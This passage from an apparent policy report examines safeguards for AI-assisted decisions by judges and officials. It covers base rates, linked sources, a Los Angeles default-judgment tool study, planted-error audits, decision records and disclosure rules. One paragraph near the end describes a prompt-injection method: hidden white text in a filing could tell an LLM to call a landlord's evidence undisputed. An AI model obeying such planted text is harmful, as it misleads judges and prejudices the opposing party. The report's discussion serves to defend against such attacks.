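A written first view can also make a judge stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which one of 27 participants had disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. A confident judge may therefore dismiss good advice, so she should write down what would change her mind. Her first view is not independent if it rests on a clerk's memo that an LLM helped to write,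 in which case the clerk has to write down a view before using the LLM.

### Asking for the strongest opposing case

Once the judge has recorded her view, she can ask the AI for several ways the case could go instead of one recommendation. In a dispute over a landlord's notice, she might ask for the best argument that the notice was valid, the best argument that it was not, and any outcome that neither side has raised. An official who favours closing a ferry route can ask for a scenario in which the closure fails and a list of what would have to happen for it to fail.

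In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe a similar approach called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible outcome but recommends none. The idea is older than AI. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), some medical procedures require a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

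The evidence that it works with LLMs is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which guided reflection, combined with AI explanations, reduced over-reliance and made people better at predicting diabetes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with a list of follow-up prompts, one of which asked it to explain why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 attempts, each time from a wrong answer to a right one. The study was small and used a 2024 model. Asking for the opposing case in a new conversation may work better, because the LLM's earlier answer is not part of that conversation.

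Each extra argument gives a judge more to read. An LLM can also write a persuasive argument for a hopeless position, which may lead the judge to think a case is evenly balanced when it isn't. A minister shown a mild, a medium and a severe scenario may choose the medium one because it looks moderate, even though whoever wrote the prompt decided what counted as medium.

The judge can reduce both risks by asking which fact the opposing case depends on and then checking it herself. If the tenant's best argument depends on the notice having arrived two days late, she can look at the postmark.

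### Replacing a single figure with a range and a base rate

A base rate is how often something happened in similar past cases. Suppose an AI system predicts that a fraud trial will last 12 days, but 30 of the court's last 40 fraud trials lasted at least 14 days. The clerk who schedules trials should look up those records before she sees the prediction. She can then ask the system for a range that should contain the true length eight times out of ten, and for the reason its estimate is so low. The defendant may have admitted most of the facts, for example. If there is no good reason, she should plan for a length closer to those of the past trials.

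Ranges and confidence figures help only if the ranges are wider and the confidence figures lower when the system is more likely to be wrong. Warren and colleagues showed 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, each with a confidence percentage. The researchers chose examples so that high confidence was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones. Participants still used 62.6 per cent of the high-confidence verdicts and only 46.5 per cent of the others.

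*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and depart from it when it was wrong. In the meal experiment, however, a confidence figure did not significantly improve on an explanation alone. The ranges in Vivalt's study of economic trials were mostly reliable, but a court would have to use its own closed cases to test a system's ranges.

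This safeguard mainly requires record-keeping, since a court cannot work out a base rate without recording how long its trials last. The clerk also has to decide which past cases are similar enough. For example, fraud trials may have averaged 18 days overall but 30 days when there were three defendants. She should choose the comparison group before seeing the AI's figure, or she may pick whichever group's average is closest to it.

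In criminal sentencing, a base rate shows only what other judges did. If they treated one group of defendants too harshly, the average will reflect that unfairness.

### Linking every claim to the file

An AI explanation gives reasons why an answer might be right, but a link to the exact passage in the file lets the reader check the answer. Kim and colleagues tested explanations and links separately on 308 people, who answered factual questions with help from a fictional LLM that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people agreed with the LLM.

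| What people saw | When the LLM was right | When the LLM was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with the LLM's wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the LLM whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of this benefit disappeared when people saw an explanation as well as the sources.

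In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants opened none of the sources. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may exist because careful people open more sources.

Warren and colleagues got much better results by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. Almost two-thirds of their participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. But 83 per cent of those who saw no written explanation opened everything, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who saw one. A court could therefore show the quotation beside each claim and hide the explanation until the reader has opened the source.

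Williams points out that manual checking can use up most of the time a tool saves. Matthewman (2026), a judge writing in Law360, says it would be "a very bad day indeed" for a judge to learn that her own order contained false citations. Checking every link would catch false citations, but her order could still omit the precedent that should have decided the case.

### The Los Angeles default-judgment study

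The most detailed test of linked sources in court work concerns debt cases in Los Angeles. If a defendant does not respond, the court can enter a default judgment, and the plaintiff wins without a trial. Only 6 per cent of defendants in these cases respond, so the court's staff are often the only people who check the plaintiff's documents. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests a year.

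Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, began by auditing 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. Trained law students made three independent checks of each case against the legal requirements, and the researchers used the majority answer. They found that:

- 4 per cent had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt that was too old to sue over;
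- 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded;
- 32 per cent had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

The researchers then worked with the court's judges and lawyers to build a tool called the Default Assistant. It converts the filings, which average about 55 pages per case, into text and finds the pages relevant to each legal requirement. An LLM, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables that matter. A program searches for each one in the original filing and discards any it can't find. The LLM then writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The user can open the original page from each citation.

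This order prevents the tool from citing an invented quotation, though the LLM can still misread a real one or miss the relevant page.

To test the tool, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers compared 204 reviews from each group. Students with the tool were 6.0 per cent more accurate, averaged across the requirements, and 25.9 per cent faster.

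The tool raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 per cent to about 94, removing almost half of the errors. It helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact. Errors about the debt's balance when the original lender wrote it off fell by 62 per cent, and errors about the last payment date and the time limit for suing fell by 47 per cent.

The study provides much less evidence about serious defects, because only 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Students caught eight of these without the tool and nine with it. The tool made a clearer difference when plaintiffs requested more than their original complaint allowed. Students caught 11 of 18 such requests without it and 17 with it.

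The researchers analysed over-reliance separately, by comparing how often aided and unaided students correctly answered the questions that the tool got wrong. Aided students corrected most of the tool's mistakes, but they tended to get slightly fewer of these questions right than unaided students did. They gained more from the tool's correct recommendations than they lost from its mistakes.

The tool alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements, and the students who used it were more accurate than the tool alone on six. This suggests that they were not simply copying it, although their advantage over it was not statistically significant. In a further test, changing the defendants' names to suggest a different race or sex changed the tool's average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

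### When staff have four minutes

The researchers estimate that the court's lawyers spend about four minutes on each case. At the students' average speed, the seven requirements would take nearly six minutes without the tool and a little over four with it, which is still slightly longer than the lawyers spend.

A shorter time limit could make the tool more valuable, because nobody can search 55 pages properly in four minutes. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had major defects, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers checked. The unaided students caught most such defects, so they were harder to outperform than the court's actual practice.

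But staff who are short of time may also stop opening the citations, which would let more of the tool's mistakes through. The EDPS cites earlier research in which time pressure made automation bias worse. The time saving could also disappear if everyone uses the full four minutes with or without the tool. The student trial cannot show the overall result of these effects. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which could also show whether staff check less carefully once they are used to the tool.

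A court with so little time can't ask for a written first view on every case, because forming one requires the full review that the tool is meant to shorten. It could ask for one on a random 5% of files. For the rest, staff could open the citations for any requirement that would block a judgment if unmet, including those the tool marks "Satisfied", because a false "Satisfied" can lead to a judgment against a person who is not there to object. Someone looking for the defect is likely to notice a false "Not Satisfied".

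Managers could easily fill the time saved with more cases. If a tool cuts the time per case by a quarter and they assign a third more cases, staff have no extra time for checking. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift.

### Review by someone who has not seen the output

A second person is a weak safeguard if she sees the AI's recommendation first. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people could adjust a recommendation before submitting a prediction. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to make smaller changes to them when they did.

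A blind reviewer gets the file and the question but not the AI's output. She decides the case herself before reading the draft decision. If she reads the draft first, it may pass on the AI's choice of facts and reasons. For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS recommends independent checks by more than one person, a record of how often they disagree, and a formal way to settle disagreements.

Blind review can almost double the work, so an office might use it only for decisions about custody or large sums, plus a random sample of the rest. A judge can't hand her case to a colleague, but she can ask for a short memo from a clerk who has seen only the filings. On a three-judge appeal court, two judges could agree not to open the AI analysis until they have exchanged their first views.

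The reviewer may still share the first person's bias. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer from another team, whose manager has no stake in the result, is more likely to object.

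### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An office can test its safeguards by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many its staff catch. The EDPS checklist recommends running such tests regularly and recording accuracy and speed. While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for the law to require tests of human oversight.

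In an invented example, a benefits office takes 200 closed files and gives each one an AI recommendation to approve or refuse. Auditors make 20 of the recommendations wrong and confirm that the other 180 are right. One group of staff decides the files with the recommendations, and a similar group decides them without.

| | Unaided reviewers | Aided reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on the 20 files with wrong recommendations | 17 | 13 |
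| Correct decisions on the other 180 files | 153 | 171 |
| Total correct | 170 | 184 |

Staff who used the tool made seven mistakes on the 20 planted files, four more than staff who worked without it. An auditor who tested only the aided group could not tell how many of those seven mistakes staff would have made anyway. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with so few files the margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the office should repeat the test or have several people decide each file.

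The tool still helped overall, because it added 18 correct decisions on the other files. In this example, it adds 10 correct decisions for every 100 right recommendations and loses 20 for every 100 wrong ones, so it improves the total as long as fewer than a third of its recommendations are wrong. The auditors chose the 10 per cent error rate for the test, so the office has to measure the tool's real error rate separately. The total number of correct decisions is also not enough to judge the tool if the office decides that wrongly refusing a benefit is worse than wrongly paying one.

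The audit also allows a rough estimate of how many errors a blind reviewer would catch. If she decided the seven files that the aided group got wrong and was right 85 per cent of the time, as the unaided group was, she would catch about six. In practice she would probably catch fewer, since a file that one person gets wrong is often hard for another.

Many offices instead monitor how often staff override the tool. The aided group overrode 13 wrong recommendations and nine right ones, or 11 per cent of the total. Now imagine a second office that receives the same recommendations and has the same override rate:

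| | Audited office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 9 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
| Override rate | 11% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 184 of 200 | 162 of 200 |

Staff who never overrode anything would have made 180 correct decisions, so the second office's overrides did more harm than good. Williams notes that a high acceptance rate may mean that a tool is reliable or that its reviewers are lenient.

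Researchers avoid the problem by counting over-reliance and its opposite separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses "corrective override" for rejecting the AI when it is wrong. An office can calculate these rates only for files where the right answer is known, so it needs an audit as well as a log of overrides.

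Planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes. If auditors plant only misspelt names and wrong dates, staff will learn to look for those and may still miss an omitted medical report. The test should include some large errors, since the people in the Oxford experiment were worst at correcting them. Auditors should use closed files or copies, so that nobody loses a benefit because of a test. Staff should know that tests happen but not which files are part of one. They may still be more alert if a test makes wrong recommendations much more common than usual.

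The EDPS also recommends testing staff regularly without the tool, which shows whether they are losing the skill to decide alone. Suppose that a year later the benefits office's unaided reviewers get only 14 of the 20 planted files right, and the aided ones still get 13. The tool now seems to lower the score by one file instead of four, but only because the staff have become worse at working without it.

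## Recording, disclosing and allowing a challenge

A decision record shows what the AI produced, who saw it and when, and why they followed or rejected it. A judge may write down the sentence she favours before she opens a risk score, but her note helps an appeal court only if it is kept in the record. Courts and ministries have to decide what goes into the record and, separately, who may read it.

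### What a reviewer needs

To reconstruct the influence of an AI system, a reviewer needs:

- the name and version of the system, because suppliers often replace a model with one that answers differently;
- the exact prompt and any documents that went with it, because the wording affects the answer;
- the full output, including any scenarios that staff discarded;
- the names of the people who saw each part, and the times;
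- the decision-maker's provisional view, with a time that shows she wrote it first;
- her reasons for following or rejecting the output.

Staff have to keep the output itself, since an LLM may produce a different one from the same prompt the next day. They also have to keep the versions they didn't use. Suppose one run in five produces a story in which a port town thrives without its ferry. An official who runs the prompt ten times has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one such story. If she files only that one, a reviewer will think the system predicted this outcome on the first run.

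The times matter because they can rule out an AI error as a cause, as they did with the football match that Copilot invented.

Some governments already require parts of such a record. Pennsylvania's state government tells staff to name the AI system and version in any document that generative AI helped write, according to WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026). Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) requires more before a court can use a high-risk AI system. The court must arrange automatic logs where technically possible, and a record of the automated sources and the degree of human supervision behind the results. But the same rules let judges buy their own subscription when the court provides no suitable tool, and a court's log is unlikely to capture what a judge does on a private account.

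### A record of one ministerial decision

In this invented example, a transport minister decides whether to end the subsidy for a ferry.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The department's LLM, with its version number; web search off |
| Prompt | Full text in annex A, with the fish plant's accounts and the school's enrolment figures; asks for six scenarios and a forecast of jobs lost within three years |
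| Output | Full text in annex B; forecasts 200 jobs lost |
| Discarded | Scenario 3, nearly the same as scenario 1; scenario 5, in which the town's only doctor leaves, which the analyst thought unlikely |
| Who saw it | Analyst: everything, 3 March. Minister: the forecast and four scenarios, 6 March |
| Provisional view | Minister, 5 March: end the subsidy; expects 120 jobs lost |
| Decision | 9 March: end the subsidy but keep the ferry terminal for three years; expects 160 jobs lost |
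| Reasons | Accepts that the plant's suppliers will lose work. Rejects part of the forecast because it counts seasonal jobs twice. Keeps the terminal because in scenario 2 a private boat company has nowhere to dock |

The minister moved her estimate 40 jobs towards the forecast, half of the 80-job gap, so her weight of advice was 0.5. The decision to keep the terminal came from a scenario, while the decision to end the subsidy was her own from the start. If the doctor leaves a year later, a parliamentary committee can see that the department had considered this possibility but the minister never read about it. The committee can then ask the analyst why she dropped scenario 5 and the minister why she let one person choose which scenarios she read.

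Software can fill in most of these entries. The minister has to write the provisional view and the reasons herself, which takes a few minutes, and these are the entries she could most easily fake. An automatic time stamp makes it harder to write the "provisional" view afterwards, but it can't show that the reasons are complete.

### Whether to tell the parties

The strongest reason for judges to disclose their use of AI is that the parties know the case and can spot what a tool left out. Disclosure works best before the ruling, because afterwards the parties may have to appeal to get a mistake corrected. It may also make judges more honest about their reasons. If a judge has to say that an LLM proposed the result, she can't present its argument as the reasoning that led her to it.

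But judges and officials need some privacy to think. A judge can try a bad idea on her clerk because nobody else will hear it. If her prompts became public, she might stop asking an AI tool to argue against her draft ruling, which is one of the more useful things it can do.

Disclosure could also damage trust in sound decisions. A tenant who loses her case may blame the AI even if the judge used it only to correct his grammar. But the National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use* reports that Sarah Smith, a circuit judge in Illinois, published a statement of how she uses AI because she believes openness increases confidence in judges. She also thought it unfair to require lawyers to tell their opponents about some uses of AI while saying nothing about her own. She offers no measurement of the effect on confidence, but her argument about fairness holds even if she is wrong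 about that effect.

A notice that appears on every ruling, such as "AI tools may have assisted in preparing this decision", is close to useless because it doesn't show which cases involved AI and gives a party nothing to check. A specific notice, such as "An AI tool summarised the evidence of the three witnesses in paragraphs 12 to 15", lets a party compare those four paragraphs with the transcript.

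A court could limit the drawbacks of disclosure by making it depend on what the AI contributed. The judge would tell the parties about any output that supplied a fact, a source or a proposed result, but could keep spelling corrections and attempts to test her own reasoning private. Sometimes a private exchange would produce something she has to disclose. If she asks the tool for weaknesses in her draft and it finds a precedent that neither side cited, the parties should get a chance to argue about it.

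### Colombia, Brazil and the United States

Colombia has one of the clearest disclosure duties. In August 2024 its Constitutional Court told the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which runs the judiciary, to write guidelines on generative AI. The Council's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) requires judges and court staff to state how and to what extent they used AI results, and where those results appear in the proceedings or decision. Its stated purpose is to let the people concerned know about the results and contest them. Judges also may not present AI-generated text as their own writing.

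The agreement allows judges to use AI for the "simulation of case-specific decision scenarios", but this is among the uses that call for special care over transparency, accountability and privacy, as are summaries of facts and testimony. The council had some reason to be strict, since about 30 per cent of respondents to its July 2024 survey of judicial staff had used AI at work, mostly generative tools in commercial and free versions.

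Brazil relies more on supervision by the courts. Menna Barreto (2026), in *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?*, argues emphatically that a judge does not have to disclose the use of AI in a decision, even though the CNJ's 2025 resolution refers to a duty to inform outside users clearly. The resolution does give the bar association, prosecutors and public defenders access to audit and monitoring reports. A defence lawyer may therefore learn how often a tool fails without learning that the judge used it in her client's case.

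The Colombian approach depends on judges disclosing that they used AI, since a party can rarely detect undisclosed use. A Brazilian log could reveal such use, but only to someone with access to the log. A court could combine the two approaches by checking a random sample of its rulings against its logs.

In the United States, courts and individual judges have often set their own AI policies, and Wu reports that they do not disclose every use. In a voluntary, general statement, Smith says that she may use AI to edit and summarise but never delegates a decision to it. This tells lawyers about her habits but not what she did in a particular case.

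### The right to an explanation

A person who receives no notice may still have a right to ask for information. In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court interpreted this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain the assessment properly, and a second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the EU what a proper explanation would contain. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on its judgment, Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure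 and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

The court suggested telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data. This is simple for a points system such as the Public Safety Assessment, because staff can recalculate the score without a given fact. An LLM has no table of points, but an office could run the same file 20 times with an unpaid debt and 20 times without it. If the model recommends refusal 18 times with the debt and 5 times without it, the applicant knows that the debt mattered and that she should check whether it is hers.

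The GDPR right covers only automated decisions, so it may not apply when an official reads an AI analysis and then decides for herself. It also covers only personal data. A resident who loses his ferry service because of a scenario about the whole town has nothing to request, because the scenario contains no data about him.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act reduces the first gap. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes it as a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, not the developer. An authority that kept no decision record would struggle to comply, because it would not know what part the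 system had played. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes some AI tools that help judges research and apply the law.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The EU amended the Act's timetable in July 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Provisions that they did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have applied since that day. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and require its developer to give the deployer the information needed for an explanation. A deployer could therefore argue that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk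 until December 2027. An applicant who needs an explanation before then is safer relying on the GDPR, if it covers her case.

### Trade secrets

Suppliers often object that an explanation would reveal how their product works. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin court let the company keep its formula secret. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, however, the EU court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking access and decides how much that person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

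This keeps a company's rivals from reading its formula, but the customer may never read it either. She then has to trust an authority to notice a flaw that she had more reason to look for. In many cases this does her little harm, because she mainly needs to know which facts about her the formula used and how they affected the result. Secrecy does more harm when the complaint is that a formula is unfair to a whole group, since nobody can show that from one person's file. An authority could let an independent expert test the system on many cases and publish only the results.

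Colombia's rules address the problem before any dispute begins. For research and case analysis, judges must avoid AI tools if they cannot find out where the training data came from, how the developer processed it, or how the tool works. Judges who applied this strictly could use few commercial LLMs, because the developers rarely publish much about their training data.

### The UK's register of algorithms

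Only people whom a decision singles out have the right to an explanation, so everyone else depends mostly on what governments publish. In the UK, public bodies describe their algorithmic tools in a common format called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which became compulsory for central government in 2024. Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?* quotes an interview from late that year in which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector "hasn’t taken seriously enough" the need for transparency about algorithms.

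The register has grown quickly since then. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, on the OECD's AI policy site, later gave a total of 125. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus*, a private collection of the records, has 136 from 73 public bodies.

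None of these totals shows how complete the register is, because nobody has published a reliable count of the tools in use. The government reportedly met its target of publishing a record for every tool in scope of the standard by the end of 2025. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so a department could meet it despite having overlooked a tool. It also left out the public bodies attached to those departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information that would endanger safety, prejudice law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people cheat the system.

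Even a complete register of tools would not show how they influenced particular decisions. A citizen could learn from it that a department has a system for analysing consultation responses, but not that a minister changed her mind after reading its summary. Managers also can't register tools they don't know staff are using, as with the unauthorised Copilot search at West Midlands Police.

### A minister's prompts

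People can use freedom of information law to obtain some of what the register leaves out. Kyle had told an interviewer that he used ChatGPT, and on 14 January 2025 his department received a request for his entire chat history. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused in its *Response* (2025) because Kyle's account mixed private and official conversations, and separating them in the exported data file would have exceeded the legal cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. But it suggested a request that would fall within the limit, for a plain text copy of the prompts Kyle had written as secretary of state and the responses he had received.

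The magazine New Scientist resubmitted its request for official conversations only, and the department released them in March. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. He had also asked which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience. ChatGPT answered the question about small businesses with a list of ten problems, according to Carrigan, in *How do government ministers use ChatGPT?*

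The list of ten problems is the only one of these answers that obviously bears on policy. The release can't show whether the list had any effect, because it doesn't include Kyle's earlier view or his reasons for what he did next.

Later requests obtained much less. A member of the public asked for the official prompts of four other ministers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department refused in April 2025, calling the request "vexatious", which in this area of law can mean simply that answering would take too much work. It said that it held the information and that its searches had returned a large volume of material. That volume is poor evidence that the four ministers used chatbots heavily, because the reply also discusses Kyle's history and an email that the published request never mentions. The department also withheld internal emails about New Scientist's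 story.

Other requests turned up nothing to release. In December 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, accepted in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025) that the Home Office probably held none of the requested information on the use of ChatGPT. According to the reply to a request made in April 2026, Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since they took office. But Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) adds that Narayan uses ChatGPT privately for "core research". The ministers may prefer to leave such work to officials, or Kyle's experience may have made them careful. Either way, a chatbot conversation that a minister regards as private can still influence the minister's thinking at work.

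### Logs, labels and what officials choose to save

Under the ICO's guidance, British officials should generally treat chatbot conversations as records. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* states that when staff use AI for work, the law covers both the prompts and the answers. An answer is not exempt just because it is wrong. If the tool stores past conversations, the public body must search it for any that a request covers. Staff should also save official material in the organisation's own filing system, with a date for deletion.

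American disclosure rules vary by state. In Washington, a reporter obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations. In Pennsylvania, the broadcaster WVIA asked more than two dozen state agencies for similar logs, and the governor's office refused, saying they were personal working papers and internal deliberations. The state's Office of Open Records largely agreed with the governor's office in February 2026. WVIA points out that Pennsylvania's policy allows staff to use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews, so most conversations that follow the policy may count as drafting and stay secret.

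Labels on finished documents could make up for some of that secrecy if officials used them. The Washington logs showed that many documents written with AI had no clear label, contrary to the state's guidelines. Irish departments have different rules, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026). The children's department requires staff to disclose AI-generated content, the enterprise department asks them to be transparent about "significant" use, and the transport department bans AI from drafting answers to parliamentary questions. The Washington case suggests that compliance with any of these rules needs to be checked occasionally against the logs.

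The US Freedom of Information Act gives officials a reason to keep poor records. No federal appeals court has reported a ruling on chatbot histories, but The National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* explains that courts look at whether an agency controls a document, relied on it and made it part of its files. An appeals court has held that the Act didn't cover some officials' browser histories because the agencies had done none of these things. An official can therefore make an AI analysis harder for the public to obtain by reading it on a personal account and not saving it to the case file. An agency can remove much of that temptation by requiring staff to do AI work on its own system and saving every conversation automatically.

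## Rules that keep the decision with a responsible person

A complete log can show that a judge let an AI system decide a case, but nobody can act on it unless a rule required the judge to decide the case herself. Courts and lawmakers have written rules that forbid judges to delegate their decisions, let people refuse a fully automated decision, require someone to oversee the system, or keep a minister answerable to parliament. Each rule works only if the person it makes responsible can notice a bad output and reject it.

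### Telling judges not to delegate

The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all their judges and staff on 31 July 2025. According to a letter to senators from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), the guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Under the guidance, judges should take extreme care when they use AI on novel legal questions, and should verify all output independently. People who use AI are accountable for the resulting work, and so are those who approve its use, so a court executive who approves a poor tool shares responsibility with the judge who relies on it.

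The Administrative Office called the guidance "temporary guideposts", to last until the courts had a permanent policy, but none appears to have followed. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who uses AI to prepare for hearings, says in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. The National Center for State Courts told Law360 that it knew of no state court system that requires AI training for judges.

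Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents. The guidance advises them against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that they cannot verify independently. The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) adds that AI will support judicial decisions but not replace them. It also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026).

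The duty to read the documents is more useful than the general statements about responsibility, because it gives the judge something to compare the output with. The guidance warns of "white text", which is instructions hidden in a document in white type on a white page. A landlord's lawyer could use white text to tell an LLM to describe the landlord's evidence as undisputed. The judge would believe the LLM's summary unless she had also read the tenant's statement, which disputes nearly everything. Having to read the file does mean that she saves less time by using the LLM.

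Nobody outside her chambers can tell whether she did, because under the same guidance judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. An appeal court may read a well-reasoned ruling without learning that the judge approved an LLM's draft after ten minutes.

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, gave a better test than either document. In 2023 he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He said that he took full personal responsibility for it, and that the tool had done a task he was about to do himself and to which he knew the answer. His responsibility was meaningful because he could recognise a wrong answer. The rule imposes the same responsibility on a judge who asks about an area of law she has never practised, even though she may not know what errors to look for.

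In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted AI as an aid to judges but not as a substitute for human reasoning, and told judges to verify what it produces. The case concerned Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena. In January 2023 he ruled in favour of a child with autism in a dispute over whether a health insurer could charge fees for the child's treatment, and included ChatGPT's answers to his legal questions in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found that he had not violated due process, because he had turned to ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying his decision.

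The Colombian test, whether the judge decided before consulting ChatGPT, is sensible but hard to apply from a written ruling. A judge who consulted ChatGPT first can write the ruling as if her own reasons came first. A time-stamped record of her provisional view would settle the question. Without one, the test mostly identifies only the judges who are candid about what they did.

Under Canada's guidelines, judges should never delegate their decision-making authority to AI, and under Brazil's rules the judge remains responsible for the final decision, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. In 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines for courts that also treat AI as an aid to judges rather than a replacement. They address courts as organisations as well as individual judges, so they are useful for problems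 that no single judge can solve, such as which tools a court should buy.

### Where bans fail

Two American rulings show how a ban and a review rule can each fail. *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the judges' explanations. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey prohibited generative AI for research and drafting in his chambers, but an intern used ChatGPT without telling him. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi normally put every draft through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. His clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft, and the court published it before anyone had reviewed it.

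A compulsory citation check before publication would probably have caught the invented cases in both rulings, whoever wrote them and with whatever tool. It is also easier to enforce than a ban, because a court can refuse to publish a ruling until the check is complete, while a judge can't monitor what an intern does on a phone. The two failures don't show how often bans fail, since interns who obey them go unreported.

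A citation check can miss some fabrications. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former chief justice of India, points out in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges* that anyone can catch a non-existent law report in 30 seconds, but "a real judgment with an invented paragraph will pass every casual check".

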